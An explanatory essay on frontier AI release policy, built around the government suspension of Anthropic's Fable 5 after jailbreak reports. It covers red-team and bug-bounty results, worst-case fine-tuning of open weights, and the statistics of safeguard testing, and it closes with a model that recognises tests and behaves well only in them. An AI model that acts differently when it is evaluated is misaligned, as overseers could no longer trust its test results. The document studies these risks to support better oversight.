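Fable's cyber filter works in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI classifier. If the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. Anthropic set the filter to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past it would probably still get nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this buffer a safety margin.

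### What the testers had found

Anthropic published its main test results on the day of the launch.

| Tester | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task, in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | No jailbreak in 2,000 submissions |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5 percent of short cyber tasks, against 57 percent on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards |
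| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | One method exploited a Firefox flaw, after five days of adapting it to the launch version |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Fable 5's final safeguards | A jailbreak for single questions within hours, and partial success with longer attacks about two days later |

The bounty results look best, but participants could not heavily automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after the filter blocked them. Anthropic acknowledged both limits.

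AISI, a British government body that tests AI models, produced the most worrying result. Its first jailbreak got Fable to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. An extended version sometimes got Fable to carry out several steps of an attack, though AISI could not reliably get it to finish a long one. AISI was still improving the method when Anthropic released Fable. It also warned that its short, improvised tests did not measure how Fable's safeguards compared with those of other models.

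Anthropic disclosed in its launch post that AISI had made "progress towards" a universal jailbreak, and gave the details in the system card, where it said it expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI had got past part of them sooner, although the long attacks that worried Anthropic most still failed. Another week or two of testing might have shown whether those attacks would keep failing, giving Anthropic a better answer to the question the government raised that Friday.

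Anthropic went ahead because, it argued, nobody can prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough for its staff to catch an attacker before the damage spread, and it began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days to help detect attacks. The plan is reasonable, but it relies on detecting attackers quickly, and the published tests mostly measured whether the filter blocked them.

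### 12 June: the order

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times (2026), required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models running.

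Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, said that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic was also disputing a separate jailbreak that a hacker had publicly claimed soon after the launch, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

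It is unclear how thoroughly the government had checked the Amazon report. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that reviewers at the National Security Agency shared the concerns. At a House committee hearing in July, reported by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the Department and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. Officials may have had stronger evidence than the Amazon report, but Anthropic had not seen any when it shut the models down.

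### An export control used as a recall

Export controls normally require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive goods or knowledge abroad. They can also apply inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private letter. Kessler said these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

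The letter to Anthropic treated the use of a hosted model as an export, which was new. Fable users receive the model's answers but not its weights. The law firm Mayer Brown doubts that the law reaches this far. Its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that put remote use of cloud software outside export controls. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that its drafters thought BIS lacked that power.

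The government's best reply is probably that access could leak some of the technology itself through distillation, in which someone collects a huge number of a model's answers and uses them to train another model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rules on deemed exports exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

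Even if the order was lawful, nationality was a poor basis for limiting the danger, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check users' citizenship, it could have kept Fable available to Americans without fixing the weakness in its safeguards. The order worked as a safety recall only because Anthropic could not check citizenship and so had to cut off everyone.

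### How much proof should a recall need?

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a commercial model. It said applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It considered the flaws in the report minor and said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix what was wrong with it.

Anthropic's later tests support this. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the added risk from what Amazon had shown was close to zero. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, and either could have repeated the comparison.

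However, a harmless demonstration does not prove that the method behind it is harmless. AISI had taken about two days to turn a jailbreak for single questions into one that helped with parts of an attack. An official reading the Amazon report on 12 June could not know whether somebody would do the same with that technique, which might have given the public something close to Mythos 5. Since a suspension is easier to undo than an attack on a hospital or a bank, this uncertainty is a good reason for a short halt, even on weak evidence. It is a less convincing reason for a longer one, because checking whether weaker models can do the same things should not take 18 days.

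Whether Anthropic was right about the rest of the industry depends on the government's standard for a recall, which officials did not state in their letter. If any successful jailbreak justifies a recall, hardly any new model could stay on sale, since no developer knows how to prevent all jailbreaks. Officials may have meant something narrower, such as a jailbreak of a model that would be exceptionally dangerous without its safeguards, which would have covered very few models in June. By the end of the month, the government was not demanding perfect safeguards, since it let Fable return while Anthropic was openly predicting more jailbreaks.

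Counting jailbreaks would be a bad standard in any case. A careful developer that sets a wide safety margin blocks more harmless requests, which gives testers more blocks to get around, so its model can look less secure. What an attacker gained is a better measure.

At Davis-Besse, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission informally wanted absolute proof of danger before closing a reactor. Commerce went to the other extreme and stopped a product before its maker had a proper chance to respond to the evidence. Neither agency had written down beforehand what evidence would justify a shutdown. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with clear and transparent procedures.

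### The terms of return

The government first restored access to Mythos 5, the version without cyber safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the model's licence requirement. American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5 again, while the public still could not use Fable. This sequence makes sense if vetting users protects better than filtering their requests.

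On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited his bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned the next day for both Americans and foreigners. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

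| Term | In place by 1 July | Left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | A new classifier aimed at the reported technique | Fewer false alarms |
| Rating jailbreaks | Four proposed factors | A standard that other companies accept |
| Government access | Voluntary testing that already existed | Wider early access to new models and their safeguards |
| Reporting | Some existing cooperation | Prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and new safeguards for officials to test |

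Only the classifier had been tested. Anthropic said that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The classifier was trained to stop that technique, so the figure shows little about how well it would stop others. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is an accurate account of CAISI's view, the government had halted a model whose original safeguards its own testers rated very highly.

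The ratings were meant to prevent another argument like the one in June. Anthropic was drafting them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposed scoring each jailbreak on four factors:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain it

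In a fuller draft, Anthropic combined the scores into a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result but not lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero on the first factor, its overall level is 0. The Amazon finding would probably have been rated 0, because weaker models could do the same thing.

This is sensible for judging a single finding, but it makes the rating depend on what other developers have released. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model discover the flaw before then would have been severe, but one that finds it today gives an attacker nothing. As with OpenAI's rival clause, a careless release by another developer would lower the severity ratings of Fable jailbreaks. Anthropic promised to start countermeasures immediately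 against the worst jailbreaks, but did not name a level at which it would switch a model off.

Anthropic's promises to the government also leave it a lot of discretion. It offered early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, with its own staff to help the testers. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to give them its threat reports before publication. It set no deadline for reporting jailbreaks, and it will presumably be the first to judge which ones are significant.

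Voluntary access can also end. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. This did not break Anthropic's June promises to the US government, but it excluded the testers who had found the most serious weakness in Fable's safeguards before launch.

### Federal review without a law

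A week before Fable's launch, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Officials therefore had a chance to raise objections before 9 June, although the order gave them no power to enforce them.

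The government stepped in earlier with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, which includes GPT-5.6 Sol. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit the series to vetted partners. OpenAI had shown officials what the models could do, and on 26 June it released them to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a "short-term step" towards a wider release within weeks. This sequence was better than Fable's because officials saw the evidence first and no customer lost a service.

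It was still not entirely voluntary. OpenAI received the request while Fable was switched off, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. If policy is set in private letters to its competitors, a developer that wants to comply can't find out what evidence would be enough.

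The White House accord of 29 September did not fill this gap. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary commitment to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor might have settled fairly quickly whether the Amazon finding mattered. But the accord has no legal force, so nobody can use it to stop a release.

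### After three days in public

The Commerce Department could halt Fable within hours only because Anthropic hosted it. If the weights had been public, the order might have been impossible to enforce and might not have legally applied, since export rules generally exempt software that is already widely available.

Users kept whatever they had obtained in those three days, which could include details of unrepaired flaws or answers collected to train another model. Anyone who had privately discovered a different jailbreak could also try it again when Fable returned. Lifting the shutdown did not make up for the time Glasswing's defenders had lost with Mythos 5, which was about two weeks, though they could still use older models.

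As a partial remedy, Anthropic could search its 30-day records for the Amazon technique and similar ones, find out who had used them, and warn the owners of any software at risk. In almost all cases it deletes the records after 30 days, so it had until about 9 July to search those from launch day. On 12 June Anthropic said that nobody had told it of a jailbreak that led to harm, which is much weaker evidence than a search that found none. The government could have made such a search a condition of Fable's return, but Anthropic did not list one among the terms.

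## Do the arguments for releasing now and managing the risk later hold up?

Anthropic defended its release of Fable 5 partly by arguing that nobody can prevent every jailbreak. This is one of seven arguments that developers, companies and governments commonly make for going ahead now and dealing with the risk later. Each is right in some circumstances, but people often use it when it isn't.

### Complete proof is impossible

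Tests can't cover every attack or accident, so a rule that demanded certainty would block every release. Regulators and developers both accept this. The NRC needs "reasonable assurance" before a reactor starts, and OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. OpenAI also wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that there is "no silver bullet for responsible deployment".

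The usual answer to imperfect safeguards is to combine several, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* traces this approach to aerospace, nuclear power and self-driving vehicles. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10 percent of attacks. One attack in a thousand gets past all three if they fail independently, but one in ten does if they all miss the same attacks. At Fukushima Daiichi, a single flood disabled nearly all the backup generators. A developer who combines safeguards therefore doesn't need a perfect one, but somebody still has to test whether they fail together.

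The argument that perfect proof is impossible only rules out certainty as the standard for release. It doesn't establish what the standard should be, or that a particular release meets it. The state official who licensed a fake company after visiting an empty building could have waited for the security equipment to arrive, and the impossibility of perfect proof didn't justify licensing the company before then.

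The argument also works in reverse, because nobody can prove that a safeguard will fail. If certainty is required, whichever side has the burden of proof will lose. At Davis-Besse, the NRC informally wanted absolute proof of danger, which it could get only by shutting the plant.

The argument for releasing now and managing the risk later holds up when the decision-maker has said beforehand how much evidence is enough and has run the feasible tests that could have shown the safeguards were inadequate.

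### Use in the world teaches what tests cannot

OpenAI's release policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is based on the idea that real use reveals dangers that laboratory testing misses. The policy began in 2019 with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in increasingly large versions so that people could study each one before the next appeared. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it had seen no significant misuse, which gave it the confidence to publish the full weights. With GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and sold access over the internet, because it wanted income for its research and could respond to misuse more easily.

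The next two years provided the best evidence for the policy. OpenAI had prepared mainly for dangers such as political disinformation, and had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on people writing long articles. A pilot study found that the cap did little to reduce violations. OpenAI then caught hundreds of people trying to misuse the model, often for purposes it had not foreseen or had expected to be rare. Some were promoting dubious medical products, and others were acting out racist fantasies. A laboratory test probably could not have revealed what people would try to misuse the model for.

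OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* turned this experience into a general strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. It argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because people can decide what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that this strategy assumes a continuous series of better models, with OpenAI learning from each one how to make the next one safe. On that view, it says, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI had earlier expected AI to jump from toy problems to changing the world, and had treated GPT-2 with unusual caution for that reason.

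The policy has since become more cautious. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) extended its reasoning from OpenAI's own learning to society's, arguing that people need time to understand each new level of ability and adapt to it. He also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Kumari, in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that AI development should move as quickly as confidence in safety allows. Two months later, OpenAI acknowledged that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI still learns from public use, but its employees now use a model first, and what OpenAI learns from their use can stop the release.

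One weakness of these arguments is that they assume gradual progress. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of the framework, warned that learning from deployment may fail in the most dangerous situations, when something changes abruptly. Even steady progress can be too fast. OpenAI released its first model with a High cyber rating in February 2026 and gave Astra a Critical rating on 1 September. Seven months is not long for hospitals and power companies to adapt, and the stakes are no longer low.

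Developers also learn mostly about common harms from a model's use. Spam shows up in usage records every day, so a developer can study it and improve its filters. But there might be only one case of someone using a model to make a pathogen, and the developer would learn about it too late to prevent the harm.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Learning from use has another drawback, which Collingridge (1980) called the "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it fairly easily but can't predict its social effects. By the time they can see the effects, the technology is often too embedded in society and the economy to control easily.

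Controlling a technology's risks takes administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support as well as technical skill, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*. A developer can switch off a hosted model years after its release, but by then thousands of businesses may depend on it. Similarly, companies had built about a hundred reactors by the time it was clear that the US government would not open a repository for spent nuclear fuel on schedule.

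Iterative deployment therefore provides knowledge about risks, but it also makes withdrawal harder, because each successful release adds customers and investors who would object.

Collingridge wanted people to prefer technologies that they could still correct easily after finding a mistake. He did not think better prediction would solve the problem. This suggests that OpenAI's argument succeeds only when mistakes are small, visible and easy to reverse, and that the developer should decide in advance what discovery would make it withdraw the model. Testing a reactor at 5 percent power roughly meets these conditions, since engineers learn how the plant behaves while it can do relatively little harm.

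OpenAI learned that GPT-2 was fairly harmless by releasing it slowly. Altman now calls the worry about the model "misplaced", but the episode is a better argument for staged release than for worrying less about the next model.

### Delay costs lives, energy or defence

Reactor companies and their supporters argue that slow approvals deprive people of clean electricity, and AI developers make similar claims about medicine and cybersecurity. Delay can do real harm. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its other reactors and burned more fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that people then used less heating in cold weather, and that this caused more deaths than the accident itself.

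This argument works only if the benefit starts soon after release and nothing else can provide it in the meantime. Japan's reactors nearly met both conditions, because they were already built and connected to homes that needed heating.

The argument from urgency does not hold up for many of the projects that rely on it. The only loss from checking safeguards first is the benefit people would have had during any delay the check adds. The American pilot reactors sell no electricity, so missing the Fourth of July deadline would not have left anyone without power. Companies that want surplus plutonium because uranium fuel is scarce still have to build factories and reactors. The government could test a storage building's security with a mock attack during that work, and the test might not delay the first electricity at all.

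The loss from withholding an AI model is also limited to what it does better than the models already on sale. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. The loss could be much larger if the new model were the first able to find a dangerous class of software flaws, but the developer could then give access only to the people who repair those flaws.

The deaths attributed to Japan's reactor closures are a good reason not to close safe reactors in a panic. But Japan closed its reactors because of an accident that waterproofing might have prevented, so anyone who blames those deaths on caution should also blame them on TEPCO's earlier delay in protecting the plant.

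### Others will release it anyway

One argument for releasing now is that a rival will soon release something equally dangerous, so holding back would prevent little harm and would leave the less careful developer in charge. Anthropic relied partly on this argument when it dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI's framework has a clause for it.

The argument that a rival will release anyway is strongest when the rival has already done so. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full GPT-2 model, so OpenAI protected very little by withholding the original for about three more months.

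More often the rival's release is only a prediction. If several developers each go ahead because they expect the others to, they can bring about a release that none of them wanted. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, also gives a reason to distrust whoever goes first. When any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each member judges separately whether the step is a good idea, the most optimistic member decides for all of them.

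Suppose a release would be harmful and ten groups are each able to make it. Each group has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and going ahead, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent. With two groups it would be 19 percent, and with twenty, 88 percent.

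Real developers use similar tests and read each other's research, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance of a harmful release would stay at 10 percent. The true figure is probably between that and the figure for fully independent developers.

The calculation partly supports the claim that somebody will release the model, but it should also worry a developer about to go first. If nine others have examined similar models and held back, their restraint is evidence that the tenth has misjudged the danger. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give some weight to the group's view instead of simply acting on their own.

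Giving every group a veto would block too many beneficial releases. If each of the ten groups has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial release, at least one will block it 65 percent of the time. Requiring a majority would work much better, because six or more of the ten would misjudge the harmful release only about once in 7,000 cases, though correlated errors would make this far more common.

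Physicists faced the same problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in several countries to keep quiet about the extra neutrons that make a nuclear chain reaction possible. His plan needed everyone to agree, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results anyway. In April, German scientists alerted their government to the possibility of a powerful new explosive.

However, rivals can change their behaviour. After India's 1974 test, the main nuclear exporters agreed on common conditions, so a country that insisted on inspections was less likely to lose the sale to one that didn't. OpenAI now says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". A developer that believes its rivals will force it to release early has a strong reason to seek such an agreement.

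The argument succeeds when an equally dangerous release has already happened, or is nearly certain to happen soon whatever the developer does. Even then, waiting a few months may be worthwhile if defenders can use the time.

### The added risk is small

A developer can accept that its model is dangerous and still argue that it adds little to what people can already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea of marginal risk into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It has six steps:

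1. Identify the threat, including who might cause the harm and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Collect evidence of how much risk an open model adds.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Under the marginal risk method, critics can't blame an AI model for information that anyone could find in a library, and the developer must supply evidence at each step. When Kapoor and his colleagues applied the method to earlier studies of misuse, they found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models.

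In August 2025 OpenAI used this kind of comparison before publishing the weights of its two gpt-oss models. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the models further, so testing them as released would have been misleading. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues instead tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the resources to build such a model from scratch.

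The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory instructions in which it had to find errors inserted by another AI model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles like those used in competitions.

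They compared the retrained model with three leading open-weight models and with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. In biology, the retrained model generally beat the other open models. It did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, where it scored one point higher. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

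On one set of questions about making biological threats, the model OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer. After the retraining, it beat the human experts' score.

The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but chance could explain the difference. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints.

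OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area. Another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights.

This was real verification, since the retraining could have produced a High rating while OpenAI still had the only copy. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the retraining may have missed the model's full potential. Their training data were fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools, and most of the biology tests measured harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. They also didn't retrain the rival open models, which made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was and so made their conclusion more cautious.

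The study's estimate is also limited because released weights are permanent. It estimated what an attacker could do with the methods of August 2025, but people can apply better methods to the same weights in 2027.

### A baseline that keeps rising

The comparison itself can also mislead. Suppose developers may release any open model that gives attackers at most 5 percent more help than the best one already available. If each new model uses the whole allowance, the help grows like this:

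| Release | Help to attackers (100 at the start) | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 5th | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| 15th | 208 | 5% | 108% |

Every developer can follow the rule and truthfully report that its own model added little, yet after 15 releases attackers have more than twice as much help. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open releases could push abilities to High or Critical without any single release being a clear jump. They recommend considering the absolute risk too.

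Measuring every release against a fixed baseline solves much of this problem. If developers could add no more than 20 percent to the starting level in total, the fourth release in the example would exceed the limit. OpenAI's High threshold for biology works somewhat like this, because OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. In its guidance on changes to reactors, the NRC also asks operators to track the cumulative effect, and it is stricter about plants whose total risk is already high.

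The argument from marginal risk holds when existing tools would let the same attackers do the same harm and the total added risk since a fixed date is still acceptable.

### Defenders should have it first

Before considering a public release, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that repair software. OpenAI describes helping defenders find and fix flaws as a "central pillar" of its approach to safety. Both companies assume that defenders can use the same ability as attackers, that defenders will act first, and that their work will last. Software repairs can meet all three conditions.

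An AI model such as GPT-6 Cyber finds software flaws much faster than people fix them. Maintainers have to check each finding, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and distribute it, and a hospital may then take months to install it. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that update slowly can end up in more danger than before.

The head start can also be very short. Vetted users had GPT-6 Cyber for only 12 days before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public. It would be better to base the public release date on the repairs, for example by waiting until maintainers have dealt with the most serious findings.

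All this depends on the developer hosting the model. Once it gives the weights to a vetted defender, one careless or dishonest employee there can leak them, and if it publishes the weights, attackers get them the same day defenders do. A developer that wants to publish could still host the model for defenders first and release the weights after the repairs are made.

*How we think about safety and alignment* mentions another option, which is to release the tools or technologies an AI system has developed without releasing the system. A browser's maintainer, for example, needs only a description of the flaw and a tested repair, not the model that found them. In cybersecurity, this would give defenders much of the benefit while exposing far less, though the developer would have to do more of the work itself.

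Biological defences take longer to develop than software fixes. Altman suggests preparing defences that work against many pathogens, but society would need them before a dangerous model became widely available. Weapons-usable nuclear material hardly helps with defence. Laboratories use small samples to calibrate radiation detectors, but a company's store of tons of plutonium doesn't protect anyone from a bomb.

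### The release can be corrected or withdrawn

OpenAI said it hosted GPT-3 instead of publishing the weights because, if the model proved harmful, it could not adjust access to published weights. Hosting has since let OpenAI act against misuse it discovered after release. OpenAI told the government in 2024 that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were abusing its models. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 is an even clearer example, since the company cut off every user within hours.

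Switching a model off prevents serious damage only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the model and decides to act in time. In September OpenAI was slow to stop an agent that its monitors had flagged promptly, even though it was watching that system closely. A criminal who uses a public model to write attack code may give no sign of it until the attack.

This argument therefore holds only if the developer can detect and stop the harm faster than it spreads, has kept the weights secure, and is willing to lose customers.

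A developer cannot withdraw open weights, so any verification has to happen before it publishes them.

Nuclear material is only slightly easier to recover, as the United States found with the uranium it had sent abroad. An operator can shut down a reactor or add protections to the plant, as Japan Atomic Power did at Tokai Daini, if someone acts before an accident.

### Between plutonium and AI models

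The argument that safety can't be proven with certainty applies equally to both fields, but it doesn't excuse a reactor operator or an AI developer for leaving out a test. The argument that delay withholds benefits also applies to both, but only for products that are ready to use. A finished power station or AI model can do good next week, while plutonium promised to a factory that hasn't been built can't.

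Learning from use also works for reactors, which engineers can start at low power. But months without a theft of plutonium show little about whether the guards would stop a capable thief. The government can learn that from mock attacks before the plutonium arrives.

The arguments about rivals and added risk are weaker for nuclear material than for AI models, because each shipment of material adds to the danger even if a rival has already supplied some. Once somebody has published a dangerous model, attackers can copy it as often as they like, so a second model of the same ability gives them little more. But if two countries each export enough plutonium for a bomb, there is enough for two bombs and a second store for thieves to attack.

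Giving defenders access first makes good sense for software flaws but almost none for plutonium. Whether anyone can reverse a release depends less on the field than on who holds the material or model afterwards. The owner of a reactor or a hosted model can still shut it down, but a developer has little power over weights that others have downloaded, just as a government has little power over plutonium in a country that refuses to return it.

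## How can one calculate whether verification is worth the wait?

Testing a safeguard delays a release, and the delay causes some loss whether or not the test finds a fault. To decide whether a test is worthwhile, a developer or regulator can compare the average loss from releasing now with the average loss from testing first. The example below uses made-up numbers for an AI model, but the same arithmetic would work for a reactor.

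### Release now or test first

The example rests on four assumptions:

- The safeguard is bad with probability 0.1. If the developer releases the model with a bad safeguard, the harm costs 1,000 units. A unit could be a million dollars.
- Each month of delay costs 10 units in lost sales and in benefits that users go without.
- A test takes three months. It exposes a bad safeguard with probability *d*, and raises a false alarm about a good one 10 percent of the time.
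- After any alarm, engineers spend two more months on a repair, which always works.

Releasing now costs 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units on average. If *d* is 0.8, testing first has three costs:

1. Three months of delay cost 30.
2. An alarm follows in 17 percent of cases (8 percent real, 9 percent false), and each repair costs 20 in further delay. That adds 3.4 on average.
3. The test misses a bad safeguard in 2 percent of cases, at a cost of 1,000 each. That adds 20.

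The total is 53.4, so testing first saves 46.6 units on average. A safeguard that sets off an alarm has a 47 percent chance of being bad, so acting on every alarm is sensible even though slightly more than half are false. A safeguard that passes still has a 2.4 percent chance of being bad, down from 10 percent before the test.

Repairing the safeguard without testing it would cost only 20, but engineers need the alarm to know what to repair. Waiting three months without testing anything would cost 130.

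A weaker test can be worse than none because of the delay it causes. The average cost of testing first is 131.8 − 98*d*, which falls below 100, the average cost of releasing without testing, only when *d* exceeds about 0.32. With *d* at 0.26, testing first costs about 106. Raising *d* to 0.8 would save about 53 units, as much as five months of delay costs, so the developer has good reason to look for a better test.

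### Where the detection rate comes from

Suppose a bad safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts on average. A single trial then misses the fault with probability 0.999, and 300 independent trials all miss it with probability 0.999 to the 300th power, or about 0.74. The 300 trials therefore have about a 26 percent chance of exposing the fault. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 1,600 trials.

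| Trials in three months | Chance of exposing a bad safeguard | Average cost of testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 106 |
| 390 | 32% | 100 |
| 690 | 50% | 83 |
| 1,610 | 80% | 53 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 39 |

The developer has to fit the extra trials into the same three months. If its testers can run only 100 trials a month, 1,600 trials will take 16 months, and the delay alone will cost 160. At that pace, no test is worth the delay, whatever its length, because each month of trials costs 10 and lowers the expected harm by slightly less than that. More testers or computers working in parallel would help.

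Testers also need to know what they can conclude from a test with no failures. Under the statistical rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A safeguard with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in *n* trials more than 95 percent of the time.

After 300 trials without a failure, the safeguard could still plausibly fail 1 percent of the time, ten times as often as the bad safeguard in the example. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials. A score of zero, like Astra's in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident, is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs the test included.

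### Attackers and models that recognise tests

These formulas assume that trials are independent and drawn from the conditions the safeguard will face in use. But attackers adapt after each refusal and reuse any method that works. A safeguard that failed against one attempt in 1,000 during testing can then fail against nearly every attempt that uses that method.

Anthropic's private bug bounty for Fable 5 received 2,000 unsuccessful submissions. If these had been independent samples of the attacks the model would face, the rule of three would have put the success rate below 0.15 percent per attempt. But the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke the model for single questions within hours.

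Testers' trials may also be too similar. If 1,610 trials are small variations on 40 jailbreaks, and the variations on each jailbreak succeed or fail together, they provide about as much evidence as 40 independent trials. The chance of exposing the bad safeguard then falls from 80 percent to about 4 percent.

An AI model that can recognise tests causes a similar problem, because the result of every trial depends on that same ability. Suppose the safeguard is the model's own training, and the training has failed. The model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks in real use, but it recognises nine in ten tests and behaves well in those. It therefore misbehaves in only one in 10,000 tests, so 1,610 trials have about a 15 percent chance of exposing the problem. If it recognises every test, *d* is zero and extra trials cannot expose the problem.

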